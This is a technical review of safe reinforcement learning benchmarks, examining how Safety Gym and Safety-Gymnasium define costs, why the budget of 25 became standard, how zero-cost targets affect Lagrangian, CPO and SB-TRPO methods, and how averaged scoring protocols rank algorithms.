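The indicator thus does not record how severe a violation is or how close the agent came to one. Ray and colleagues defend summing costs by arguing that equal sums typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk. That is reasonable for time spent in a uniformly dangerous area, but less so for collisions at different speeds.

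Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* recommends indicator costs, which only record whether an event occurred, because they make constraints easier to specify. The average cost is then a frequency, so a limit of 25 in 1,000 steps means the agent may be unsafe 2.5% of the time. With graded costs, the designer also has to decide how much speed at a vase is as bad as a given depth inside a hazard. *Cost Function*, a documentation page for another safe reinforcement learning library, allows both binary and graded costs. One of its examples adds 10 for a collision and handles being near an obstacle separately, and the user decides what such numbers mean.

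### One number for every kind of violation

Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020), which connects Safety Gym to the company's training library, lists seven safety channels that Safety Gym reports alongside the aggregate cost. Hazards, pillars, buttons and gremlins have one channel each, and vases have three, for contact, displacement and velocity. The aggregate cost is 1 if any channel is positive, so a robot that pushes a vase while inside a hazard receives a cost of 1 per step, the same as for either violation alone.

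Safety-Gymnasium may count simultaneous violations differently from Safety Gym. According to its reference page for *BaseTask*, each type of object calculates its own cost, the task combines the results, and all costs are 0 or 1 by default. The task could therefore add the costs or cap the total at 1. If the task adds them, violations involving two types of object in the same step cost 2, and those steps use up a budget of 25 twice as fast as in Safety Gym. A fair comparison of scores across the two suites depends on knowing which method the task uses.

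The aggregate also doesn't show which rule the robot broke. Separate limits could permit 25 steps in hazards but no contact with gremlins, whereas a policy limited only by the aggregate could use its whole budget on gremlins. Like Ray and colleagues, Gronauer (2022) uses a single cost in the Run tasks of *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a similar benchmark built on a free physics engine. Leaving the track and driving too fast both add to that cost. Ubisoft warns that the regular Lagrangian method can become unstable and inefficient with several constraints, which is a practical reason to use few.

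Merging the cost channels does not weaken a hard constraint that covers every kind of violation, because the aggregate is zero exactly when every channel is zero. It does limit designers who want different budgets for different hazards, but they may well be using expected-cost methods. I would therefore not count merging as a bias against strict constraints.

### Driving on after a violation

After leaving the hazard, the robot continues its task until the time limit. The settings in *engine.py* end an episode early if the simulator cannot find room for a new object, but that is a technical failure unrelated to safety. Safety-Gymnasium has separate signals for the end of a task and the end of the time limit, so its tasks can end early. The example loop in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* adds each step's cost to a running total until either signal appears.

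Because the episode continues, the robot can make up for any violation. If it hits a gremlin at step 10, it has 990 steps left to earn reward, and it can still finish within its cost budget by being careful. If the gremlin stands for a person, the robot should not learn that it can make up for the collision. Ray and colleagues reject defining safety as the ability to undo every mistake, since that would also forbid useful irreversible actions. In their own environments, though, the robot can always continue after an unsafe event.

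The total also measures time spent in violation more than the number of incidents. One 25-step crossing of a hazard adds as much to the total as 25 separate one-step incursions, and telling them apart requires a record of consecutive violations.

The robot's standard observations do not include a record of past violations, which chance constraints and almost-sure budgets require. By default, they also omit the fraction of the episode remaining, which would help the robot decide how fast to use up a budget.

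Some methods confine the robot to a set of safe states, and their guarantees apply inside that set. If the robot leaves it, the benchmark adds cost for every further step outside. An agent trained with an expected-cost constraint has usually had plenty of practice driving out of hazards, but one trained with a strict method may have had none, because it almost never enters them. Its rare failures could therefore last many steps and accumulate a high cost.

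Continuing an episode after a violation helps training. A robot that had to restart at its first violation would see little of the task early in learning and would never learn how to recover from one.

### Discounted training, undiscounted scores

Safety Gym's protocol scores the undiscounted sum of costs, but papers often describe these benchmarks as tests of a discounted constraint, and Ji and colleagues define the cost with discounting in their formal set-up. The discounting comes from the training code, where the critics typically use γ = 0.99. Gronauer also limits the undiscounted cost but trains with γ = 0.99.

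The two sums can disagree badly. The table compares them over 1,000 steps, with the discounting starting at step 0:

| Pattern of unsafe steps | Episodic cost | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.025 at every step | 25 (expected) | 2.5 (expected) |
| The first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| The last 25 steps | 25 | 0.001 |
| The last 633 steps | 633 | 2.5 |

An unsafe event at step 500 has a weight of 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. If the benchmark enforced a limit of 2.5 on the discounted cost from the start of the episode, a robot could avoid hazards for 367 steps and then stay in one until the end without exceeding the limit.

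Whether training actually tolerates such behavior depends on what drives the multiplier λ. In Ray and colleagues' formulation, the quantity to constrain is the average undiscounted cost, so λ rises as long as that average is above 25. The policy itself learns from discounted estimates. The code in Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods* trains it on

(A_reward − λ · A_cost) / (1 + λ)

where each A is an advantage and the division keeps the updates from growing with λ. When λ follows the undiscounted average, it sets the overall pressure to reduce cost, and the discounted critic determines which actions take the blame.

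This arrangement prevents the worst case in the table, because 633 unsafe steps would push λ up sharply. The discounting also restarts from each state the robot visits. An unsafe step at step 500 has almost no weight from step 0 but a weight of 0.90 from step 490, so the actions just before it are penalized most. Early decisions that lead to unsafe steps much later are penalized far less. If the robot commits to a dangerous route 300 steps before it enters a hazard, the weight is only 0.05.

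Other implementations let the discounted critic drive λ as well. *CAL*, which zifanwu published in 2024, is the code for an algorithm that reuses old experience. For Safety Gym tasks, it converts an episodic limit d over T steps into a discounted target:

target = (d / T) · (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the target is 2.5. The code raises λ when the critics' average estimate, plus an optional margin for their disagreement, exceeds the target.

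The conversion assumes that costs are spread evenly over the episode, which sounds like an invitation to postpone violations. But zifanwu's code averages the estimates over states from all parts of past episodes, instead of using only the starting state. Suppose the stored states are evenly spread over the steps of an episode and the critics are accurate, and ignore any costs they predict beyond the time limit. An unsafe step at step j then adds

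(1/T) · (1 − γ^(j+1)) / (1 − γ)

to the average. This is 0.099 at step 500 and 0.100 at step 900, so late violations count almost equally. At step 10 it is only 0.010, because few earlier states exist from which the critics could have predicted the violation. The result is a fair approximation of the benchmark's score, with a blind spot at the start of the episode.

The mismatch mainly affects expected-cost methods, especially their theory. For example, CPO's worst-case bound limits discounted cost, so even a tight version would not directly guarantee a score of 25. A method for almost-sure budgets can avoid the problem by counting unsafe steps without a discount, as the benchmark does.

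### Binary cost and signed margin

Many methods for state-wise safety start from a signed margin, a number that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe ones. For hazards, a natural choice is

h(s) = distance to the nearest hazard's center − hazard radius

With a radius of 0.3 meters, the margin and the benchmark's cost compare as follows:

| Distance to center (m) | Margin h (m) | Cost |
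|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.29 | −0.01 | 1 |
| 0.05 | −0.25 | 1 |

Reachability methods estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on, and control barrier functions limit how fast the margin may shrink. With an indicator cost, a reachability method can still determine whether a violation will ever occur, but not how narrowly the robot will avoid one. An indicator is even less useful as a barrier function because it is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps. Restoring the graded costs in *engine.py* would not fully solve this, since a cost for moving a vase is still zero until the vase moves.

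An ordinary cost critic can also learn to predict hazards in advance. If the robot is certain to enter a hazard in 20 steps, the discounted cost from its current state is at least 0.99^20, or about 0.82, even though the immediate cost is 0. However, the agent has to experience entering hazards to learn this. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that standard algorithms without a dynamics model or a store of past experience must keep having unsafe experiences to learn about them. That is acceptable if only the final policy matters, but not for a method meant to be safe during training. All five algorithms that Gronauer tested had violations during training, and he suggests that algorithms of this type may be unsuitable where constraints must hold at all times.

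Sparse costs can also cause problems for expected-cost methods. In Gronauer's Gather tasks, the agent collects apples and incurs cost only when it touches a bomb. Even after hyperparameter tuning, the Lagrangian method exceeded the cost limit by 9% with one robot and 35% with another. CPO and two other constrained methods stayed within the limit in all four Gather tasks.

The robot can at least get the missing warning from its sensors. In Safety-Gymnasium, each lidar reading rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as an object gets closer. With the default range of 3 meters, a reading of 0.9 means that the object is 0.3 meters away, so a method could estimate the margin from its observations. A researcher could also calculate it exactly from the positions of the robot and every hazard, which are accessible through *engine.py*. The environments therefore allow state-wise methods, consistent with Ray and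 colleagues' decision to leave the constraint function to the algorithm.

Fair comparison is harder because a method that reads exact positions from the simulator has information that the standard Lagrangian baselines lack, and a better result may be due to that information. If the method has to learn from the binary cost instead, it loses the margin it was designed to use. In either case, a robot that passes a hazard with a centimeter to spare gets the same safety score as one that stays a meter away.

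## The budget of 25 and what happens when it is set to zero

The cost signal counts unsafe steps, and the budget sets how many are acceptable. The number 25 first appears in the experiments of Ray and colleagues, who list it with settings such as batch size and neural network width. They treat it as a hyperparameter, do not derive it from any safety requirement, and use the same value for every robot and every constrained task.

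A limit of 25 was not yet standard a year later, when Stooke and colleagues used 200 for an experiment with the Doggo robot. It became standard through software and habit. The example code in the documentation of Safe Policy Optimization sets the limit to 25.0, and *SGPC* (2026), a paper on algorithms that reuse old experience, calls 25 the default and also tests the tighter limits of 15 and 5. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 25 on all ten of its tasks, except where a competing method's formulation requires something else.

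*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats 25 as the benchmark's "native" limit. Its method limits cost at each step, so the budget d must be converted into a per-step threshold, d(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 0.25, ten times the result of dividing 25 by 1,000 steps. The paper then compares rewards only among methods that met the native limit. A researcher with a per-step method therefore has to do a conversion before the comparison, whereas a Lagrangian method takes d as an input.

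### What an average of 25 permits

A budget of 25 lets a policy be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps, on average. Markov's inequality extends the earlier bound on P(N ≥ 1), where N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, to any threshold k > 0:

P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N] / k

because every episode with k or more unsafe steps contributes at least k to the average. With an average of 25, the worst cases are:

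| Event in an episode | Highest possible share of episodes |
|---|---|
| At least 1 unsafe step | 100% |
| More than 25 unsafe steps | 96% |
| At least 250 unsafe steps | 10% |
| All 1,000 steps unsafe | 2.5% |

The budget therefore puts no limit on the any-violation rate, the share of episodes with at least one unsafe step. It also barely limits the share of episodes that exceed the budget. A policy can pass with 26 unsafe steps in 96% of its episodes and none in the rest.

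A budget of 0.01 would cap the any-violation rate at 1%, but it allows an average of one unsafe step per 100 episodes, which is difficult to measure during training. If an algorithm runs 20 episodes between updates, the lowest averages it can observe are 0 and 0.05, so a single unsafe step puts the measured average at five times the limit.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) tried a limit of 0.1, which would cap the share of episodes with any violation at 10% if costs were summed without discounting. The Lagrangian methods in that evaluation were sensitive to the learning rate of the multiplier λ, and oscillations in λ caused visible deviations in the learning curves.

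### Why the multiplier needs room on both sides

At a positive budget, the update can correct a λ that is too high or too low, although not smoothly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for a fixed policy, the λ that minimizes the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its largest permitted value as the average cost crosses d. Because this jump skips moderate values, the gradual update finds a moderate penalty only by pushing λ up and down as the policy responds.

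With d = 0, λ can no longer move down. Average cost cannot be negative, so the update becomes

λ ← λ + η · (average cost)

and, as Wagner, Kanwar and Ong point out in *SB-TRPO* (2025), the multiplier can only increase. Suppose that λ starts at 0, η is 0.01, and the average cost falls steadily from 50 to 0 over 200 batches. With a budget of 25, λ climbs to about 12.5 in the first half of this period and is back near 0 at the end. With a budget of zero it ends at about 50 and stays there. SafePO's policy update divides by 1 + λ, so the reward then has a weight of only 2% for the rest of training, even if a much smaller penalty would have kept the robot safe.

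SafePO adjusts λ with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, so the actual values would differ. But Adam cannot decrease λ if none of the gaps are negative, so the initial value and learning rate matter a great deal. According to OmniSafe's documentation, high values of either can lead to low reward and low values can lead to violations, even at ordinary budgets.

A tiny positive budget barely helps, because the multiplier can decrease by at most ηd per update, where η is its learning rate and d is the budget. At d = 0.01, reversing the increase from one batch with an average cost of 50 takes 4,999 batches without a violation. If no policy can reach zero cost, a multiplier with a zero budget never stops growing.

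PID control only partly changes this. The proportional and derivative terms shrink as the cost falls, so the total penalty can fall even at d = 0, but the integral term still adds up non-negative gaps, so it cannot fall. With Wagner and colleagues' coefficients (K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01), a policy with a steady average cost of 50 over 100 updates would have a proportional term of 5 and an integral term of 50. If its cost then dropped to zero, λ would fall only from 55 to 50.

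*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the integral grows rapidly when the constraint is very tight and the initial policy is unsafe. Its remedy replaces the running sum I with a weighted average,

I ← I + w(gap − I)

so that old violations fade. At a zero budget this lets λ come down again, but it also lets the penalty disappear once the robot has been safe for long enough. If the task rewards driving through hazards, such a controller would settle where violations are just frequent enough to sustain the penalty.

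### How much the limit matters from task to task

The effect of a given budget also depends on the task, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last, to train agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four were level 1 tasks with the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and four were velocity tasks with different simulated bodies (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant).

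For each task, they first fixed λ at 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and plotted return against cost. The upper edge of the plot, the Pareto frontier, shows the best return available at each level of cost, and its slope is the increase in return per additional unit of cost. They then compared the best fixed λ with ordinary gradient updates and PID updates of λ at two cost limits per task. The experiments took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each, with ten random seeds per setting.

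The frontiers have very different shapes. In Circle, return drops steeply if the cost has to go below about 20, and raising the budget beyond that adds little return. In Button, the slope is roughly constant. Hopper's frontier is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that.

For the navigation tasks, the table gives the best fixed λ and the results of the gradient update, averaged over the last 5% of training:

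| Task | Best fixed λ at limit 10 / 25 | Return (cost) at limit 10 | Return (cost) at limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 / 0.80 | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.8 (19.9) |
| Goal | 4.67 / 2.31 | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.8 (25.5) |
| Button | 7.95 / 4.33 | 0.5 (7.8) | 5.6 (26.7) |
| Push | 2.24 / 0.73 | 0.6 (8.9) | 4.4 (25.4) |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 doesn't reduce the return in Circle but reduces it by 71% in Goal. The best λ at a limit of 25 varies sixfold between tasks, even though Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that λ = 1 would balance reward and cost in every task. Ranking algorithms at a limit of 25 therefore combines results from tasks where the budget is severely restrictive and tasks where it hardly matters.

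No update rule was consistently best. In Goal at a limit of 10, the PID version had an average cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit, although Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of PID coefficients, with no derivative term. On the velocity tasks, they raised the limit from 25 to 400, but the gradient update benefited little. Hopper's return stayed at about 1,683, and Ant's fell from 3,387 to 2,727.

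They recommend testing at several limits, which they chose to cover both steep and flat parts of each frontier:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

The recommended limits include neither the conventional 25 nor zero. Testing at several limits is a sensible way to compare Lagrangian methods with one another, but the slope of the resulting frontier only measures how much reward is given up for safety. It doesn't show how much harm is tolerable. Even the strictest recommended limit, 5, allows a violation in every episode.

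Spoor and colleagues also found large differences between seeds, so a method that meets the limit on average may still produce individual policies that do not. They ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter limit than the actual safety requirement.

### The case for a target of zero

Wagner and colleagues object to positive thresholds mainly because, where any violation would be a catastrophe, such a threshold confuses the specification of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. The specification is that violations must not happen. The threshold is the amount of violation the algorithm needs to make progress, which varies with the task, the network and the other settings. In their experience, it was around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Push with the Point robot, and well below 1 on the velocity and Circle tasks.

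Wagner and colleagues propose setting the expected cost to zero, which for non-negative costs is the same as almost-sure safety. *AutoCost* (2023) had already pursued this goal with general safe reinforcement learning algorithms. Wagner and colleagues care only about the final policy and assume that training happens in a simulator, where violations do no harm.

CPO can in principle accept a cost limit of zero, but a small example with two decisions shows how it gets stuck. In the first state, action a leads to a second state, and reaching that state earns the reward. In the second state, a is unsafe and b is safe, so the best policy is a, then b. If the policy chooses a with probability p in the first state and q in the second, expected cost is proportional to pq and expected reward is proportional to p.

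CPO maximizes reward only if the trust region contains a policy that meets the limit. Otherwise it takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. The divergence limit keeps p and q strictly between 0 and 1, so pq never reaches zero and every step is a recovery step. A recovery step can lower q, which is harmless, or lower p, which reduces reward. It never raises p, because that would add cost. If p starts at 0.5, CPO never earns more than half of the best possible reward, although a perfectly safe policy could earn all of it.

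Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimization (SB-TRPO) demands less cost reduction per update. Let c* be the lowest expected cost of any policy in the trust region around the current policy π_k. The next policy is the solution of

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) − β(J_C(π_k) − c*)

within the same trust region, where the safety bias β is between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 40, the lowest reachable cost is 36 and β is 0.75, the new policy may cost at most 37, and among all such policies the update picks the one with the highest reward. Setting β = 1 gives CPO with a limit of zero, except that ties during recovery go to the policy with more reward. In the two-state example, β < 1 leaves some of the permitted change for lowering q without lowering p.

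Wagner and colleagues prove that this update converges to the lowest achievable cost for any positive β. If β < 1, it also converges to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and an exact solution at every step. It does not require a zero-cost policy to exist.

A neural network needs an approximation. The practical algorithm computes one step Δ_r that would most improve reward and another, Δ_c, that would most reduce cost, both within the trust region. It then takes the mixture

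Δ = (1 − μ)Δ_r + μΔ_c

with the smallest μ that achieves the fraction β of the possible cost reduction. For instance, if Δ_r would raise cost by 2, Δ_c would lower it by 4 and β is 0.75, the mixture has to lower cost by 3, which gives μ = 5/6.

For this version, a second theorem guarantees that cost falls whenever its gradient is not zero, given exact gradients and a small enough step. It also guarantees that reward does not fall, but only if β < 1 and the cost-reducing step is at an angle of at most 90° to the reward gradient. The angle condition may not hold in a navigation task, since the shortest route to the goal may lead through a hazard.

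### Results with the limit at zero

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten methods from SafePO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using level 2 for the navigation tasks. They set the cost limit of all ten methods to zero, trained for 20 million steps with five seeds, and used β = 0.75 throughout. Besides average cost, they report the share of episodes without a violation and the "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

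Each cell below gives the any-violation rate followed by the safe reward. TRPO is the trust-region algorithm that CPO extends with a cost constraint.

| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1%, 7.5 | 14%, 7.5 | 19%, 11 | 1%, 0.96 |
| Point Push | 21%, 0.33 | 41%, −0.29 | 22%, −0.49 | 23%, −1.2 |
| Car Push | 29%, 0.38 | 35%, −0.13 | 11%, −0.19 | 7%, −1.3 |
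| Point Goal | 32%, 1.6 | 53%, 1.3 | 21%, 0.09 | 14%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 34%, 1.4 | 55%, 1.2 | 25%, 0.23 | 18%, −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0%, 860 | 42%, 510 | 40%, 72 | 0%, 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 2%, 48 | 43%, 18 | 67%, 1.3 | 1%, −3.8 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of the eleven methods with a positive safe reward on all seven tasks. The Lagrangian methods either stayed unsafe or hardly did the task, both of which are likely with a multiplier that can only rise. With a target of zero, PPO-Lagrangian had average costs of 42 and 54 on the two Goal tasks, above even the usual budget of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian was safer on those tasks but hardly did them, and the PID version had a negative average return on all four Push and Goal tasks.

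CPO's negative returns on those tasks mean that it did worse than a robot that never moves, which would earn about zero and violate nothing if it did not start inside a hazard. The angles between updates and gradients fit the two-state example. In Car Circle, the updates of CPO and its descendant C-TRPO were mostly at 90° or more to the reward gradient, while those of SB-TRPO were mostly at 60° to 70°.

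However, SB-TRPO also missed its target on the harder tasks. Its average cost on both Goal tasks was 18, which is within the standard budget of 25, yet about a third of its episodes contained a violation. Dividing 18 by the violation rate gives an average of roughly 55 unsafe steps in each of those episodes. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods. They recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

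The comparison is somewhat uneven. The competitors ran with SafePO's default settings, including the initial multiplier of 0.001 and the learning rate of 0.035 that its documentation lists with a limit of 25. Nobody retuned these settings for a limit of zero, whereas β came from a light search between 0.6 and 0.9. Also, if a policy's returns are negative, a violation raises its safe reward by replacing a negative return with zero.

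β is also a tuning parameter. In theory it affects only the path to zero cost, but after 20 million steps it still determined how safe the policy was. In a variant of SB-TRPO with learned critics, raising β from 0.75 to 0.8 cut the any-violation rate in Car Goal from 60% to 38% and the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. Adjusting β therefore trades reward against safety, much like adjusting d, although β does not set an acceptable number of violations.

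Wagner and colleagues then gave four of the competitors a limit of 15. On Swimmer Velocity, the any-violation rate of all four rose to at least 99%, up from 1% in CPO's case. Markov's inequality does not rule out rates this high at that limit.

With the higher limit, CPO's safe reward in Car Circle rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. CPO's any-violation rate rose from 1% to 46% and C-TRPO's from 3% to 31%. Wagner and colleagues write that the higher limit did not substantially improve rewards on the easier tasks, but in Car Circle that is true of the two Lagrangian methods and not of CPO or C-TRPO.

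In Point Goal, a cost limit of 15 gave Reward Constrained Policy Optimization a safe reward of 1.0 and an any-violation rate of 29%, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 32%. These results support the claim that thresholds act as tuning parameters, since a positive threshold lets stalled methods make progress again. They also show why researchers who use those methods would want a positive threshold.

### When a soft budget is appropriate

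Wagner and colleagues accept positive budgets for soft constraints such as wear, or a battery that has to last until the end of a mission. An expected-cost constraint is right for wear, which accumulates over thousands of episodes, because the average per episode determines when the joint needs replacing. But a battery that starts each mission full has to last through that mission. If missions use exactly one charge on average, the robot may well run out on half of them. For a battery, the designer needs an almost-sure budget or a limit on the share of missions that exceed the budget.

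*OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, includes a budget for a consumable, the power that the actuators use. It reports results for two constrained algorithms, CPO and CUP, trained at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO earned less reward and pressed keys less accurately at the two strictest limits. CUP showed no consistent pattern and was least accurate at the loosest limit. Neither got its average cost down to 4.32 within 5 million steps. The evidence is weak, with three seeds per limit, but it suggests that a single budget is a poor test even where budgets make sense.

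Ray and colleagues' saturation-point argument supports having some threshold, but nobody has shown that safety requirements saturate at 25. The same number is unlikely to be right for touching vases, entering hazards and exceeding a speed limit. When two agents both meet the limit and earn equal returns, Ray and colleagues rank the one with the lower cost rate over training higher, so they don't treat 25 as a saturation point in their own evaluation either.

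The random layouts provide a better argument. If a robot cannot do its task in some layouts without a violation, requiring zero violations may leave only useless policies, or none at all. Wagner and colleagues tested eleven methods, and none got its any-violation rate below 7% on a Push or Goal task. The methods that came closest to that rate earned negative returns. But they measured these rates during training, when the policy adds random noise to every action, so the noise, not the layout, may have caused some of the violations.

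Even if zero cost is unachievable, that justifies a budget near the lowest achievable cost, not a budget of 25. The amounts of violation that Wagner and colleagues found necessary for learning were all below 25, and they were below 1 on the velocity and Circle tasks.

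## How averaged scores rank the algorithms

The budget determines which policies pass, but comparing algorithms requires more than a pass or fail result. A single training run has thousands of episodes, and researchers repeat it across tasks and random seeds. Ray and colleagues reduce these results to three numbers per algorithm, mostly by averaging.

### The scoring protocol of 2019

During training, Ray and colleagues track the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, or cost per training step. They then rank agents by two rules. Any agent that exceeds the budget on average is worse than any agent that stays within it, regardless of return. Between two agents that meet the budget and have trained for equally long, one dominates if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and does at least as well on the other measure. They add that different rules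 may suit different situations.

Returns and costs vary greatly between tasks. Before combining tasks, they therefore divide each result by that of PPO trained on the same task with no constraint:

normalized return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalized violation = max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c(PPO) − d)

normalized cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

Here J_r and J_c are the average undiscounted return and cost per episode, ρ is the cost rate, and the second formula assumes that PPO exceeds the budget. If PPO averages 225 unsafe steps in a task and another algorithm averages 65, the other algorithm's normalized violation is 40/200 = 0.2. The last step averages the scores over tasks and seeds. An algorithm counts as safe if its average violation is within noise of zero.

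Every stage loses some information:

| Combined over | What the result no longer shows |
|---|---|
| Steps of an episode | Whether unsafe steps came singly or in one long run |
| Episodes | How much the cost varies from one episode to the next |
| Training | When the violations happened |
| Tasks | Which robots or tasks the algorithm failed on |
| Seeds | Whether one training run went badly wrong |

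The protocol subtracts the budget after averaging over episodes but before averaging over runs, so a safe episode can offset an unsafe one only within the same run. With a budget of 25, two runs with average costs of 0 and 50 have an average excess of 12.5, but a single run in which half the episodes cost 0 and half cost 50 has no excess. Subtracting the budget from each episode's cost before averaging would give 12.5 in both cases.

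Dividing by PPO's results can make an algorithm look safer on harder tasks. CPO's normalized violation was 0.757 on the level 1 tasks and 0.428 on the more crowded level 2 tasks. But unconstrained agents have much higher costs on level 2, which makes the denominator larger. If PPO exceeded the budget by 50 on level 1 and by 175 on level 2, CPO's excess at those scores would double from 38 to 75.

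### Why the Lagrangian methods came first

The original results date from 2019. Ray and colleagues trained the Point and Car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds per task. They tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results don't show the best each type of algorithm can do. Each cell gives the normalized return followed by the normalized violation:

| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
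|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.24, 0.026 | 0.331, 0.018 | 0.784, 0.593 |
| Point | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 | 1.005, 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.794, 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 | 0.552, 1.065 |

Both Lagrangian methods rank above CPO because their violations are close to zero. Ray and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods enforce the constraint more or less reliably, while on virtually every task approximation errors keep CPO from fully satisfying it. This contradicts the original CPO paper, although Ray and colleagues' version of CPO left out the learned failure predictor which that paper used to shape the costs.

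Over all 18 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian earned a third of PPO's return and PPO-Lagrangian about a quarter. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian earned none of it, so a motionless Doggo would have earned about as much. PPO-Lagrangian nevertheless ranks above CPO, which earned 55% of PPO's return on those tasks but exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did.

That ranking makes sense if each unsafe step represents an injury, because a robot that does nothing injures nobody. It is harsh if each unsafe step only causes wear, because an agent with an average cost of 26 and an excellent return ranks below one that does nothing.

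The low average violations of the Lagrangian methods could also include very unsafe runs. With 18 tasks and three seeds, each score averages 54 runs. If one run were as unsafe as unconstrained PPO and the other 53 stayed within the budget, the average violation would be 1/54, or 0.0185, which is about TRPO-Lagrangian's score. A tiny excess in every run could give the same average. The paper's learning curves show each task separately, but the summary score used to rank the algorithms can't distinguish these cases.

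The ranking of the two Lagrangian methods depends on which tasks are averaged. Over all 18 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245), so neither dominates. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six tasks for researchers with limited computing power. On those six, TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, with a higher return (0.565 against 0.38) and a slightly lower cost rate (0.322 against 0.323).

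None of this is direct evidence of a bias against strict constraints, because all three constrained algorithms target expected cost. The dominance rule even gives strict methods some protection. An agent that never incurs cost during training has a cost rate of zero, so an agent that uses its budget cannot dominate it, however much reward that agent earns. Strict methods lose this protection if researchers rank the agents within the budget by return alone, as *Stochastic Decision Horizons* does. An agent with an average cost of 24 then beats an agent with no violations if it earns slightly more reward. The rule also doesn't protect a method that becomes perfectly safe only at the end of training, because the cost rate includes the costs it incurred earlier.

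### What the cost rate measures

Ray and colleagues call the choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial" but give several reasons for choosing it. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened per step. Unlike total cost, it allows comparisons between training runs of different lengths. It counts every unsafe step, whereas a sum of violations would count only the cost above the budget. It is also easy to relate to the budget, since a cost rate of at most 25/1,000 = 0.025 means the average training episode was within the limit.

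They also acknowledge two weaknesses. One is that a long run can hide a dangerous start, because the cost rate is averaged over all of training. Suppose an agent averages 100 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode for the first million steps of training and 15 for the next nine million. Its cost rate is 0.1 after the first million steps but 0.0235 at the end, which is within the target.

The other weakness is that the cost rate cannot distinguish oscillating costs from steady ones. A run whose average batch cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as a run that stays at 25. Ray and colleagues regard the oscillating run as clearly less desirable but still consider cost rate a good measure on balance. This weakness matters particularly for Lagrangian methods, since their costs tend to swing around the budget.

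### Two meanings of "violation rate"

Counting bad episodes avoids some of these problems, and recent papers often report a violation rate. They don't all count the same thing.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts episodes whose total cost exceeds the budget of 25. Its method, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), is another way to update the multiplier λ. ADRC gradually lowers the target from the agent's initial cost to 25, and estimates and cancels disturbances such as noise in the measured cost. The theoretical guarantees apply to the expected cost, and the paper explicitly does not claim almost-sure safety for individual episodes.

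The results show how much an average can leave out. On the Swimmer velocity task, Zhang and colleagues compared ADRC with PID control of the multiplier and measured the trained policies:

| Algorithm | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 22.44 | 28.0% |
| TRPO with PID | 21.34 | 37.9% |
| PPO with ADRC | 16.77 | 14.2% |
| TRPO with ADRC | 19.03 | 12.2% |

All four combinations of algorithm and controller pass the usual test of keeping average cost within the budget. With either controller, whichever of PPO and TRPO has the lower average cost also has more episodes over the budget. ADRC has a lower average cost and fewer episodes over the budget than PID.

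During training, average cost and the share of episodes over budget can rank two methods in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues also tested the controllers in the Car Circle task with DDPG, an algorithm that reuses old experience. The ADRC version had an average cost of 23.8, within the budget, and the PID version had 30.9. But 51.5% of the ADRC version's episodes exceeded the budget, compared with 39.8% of the PID version's.

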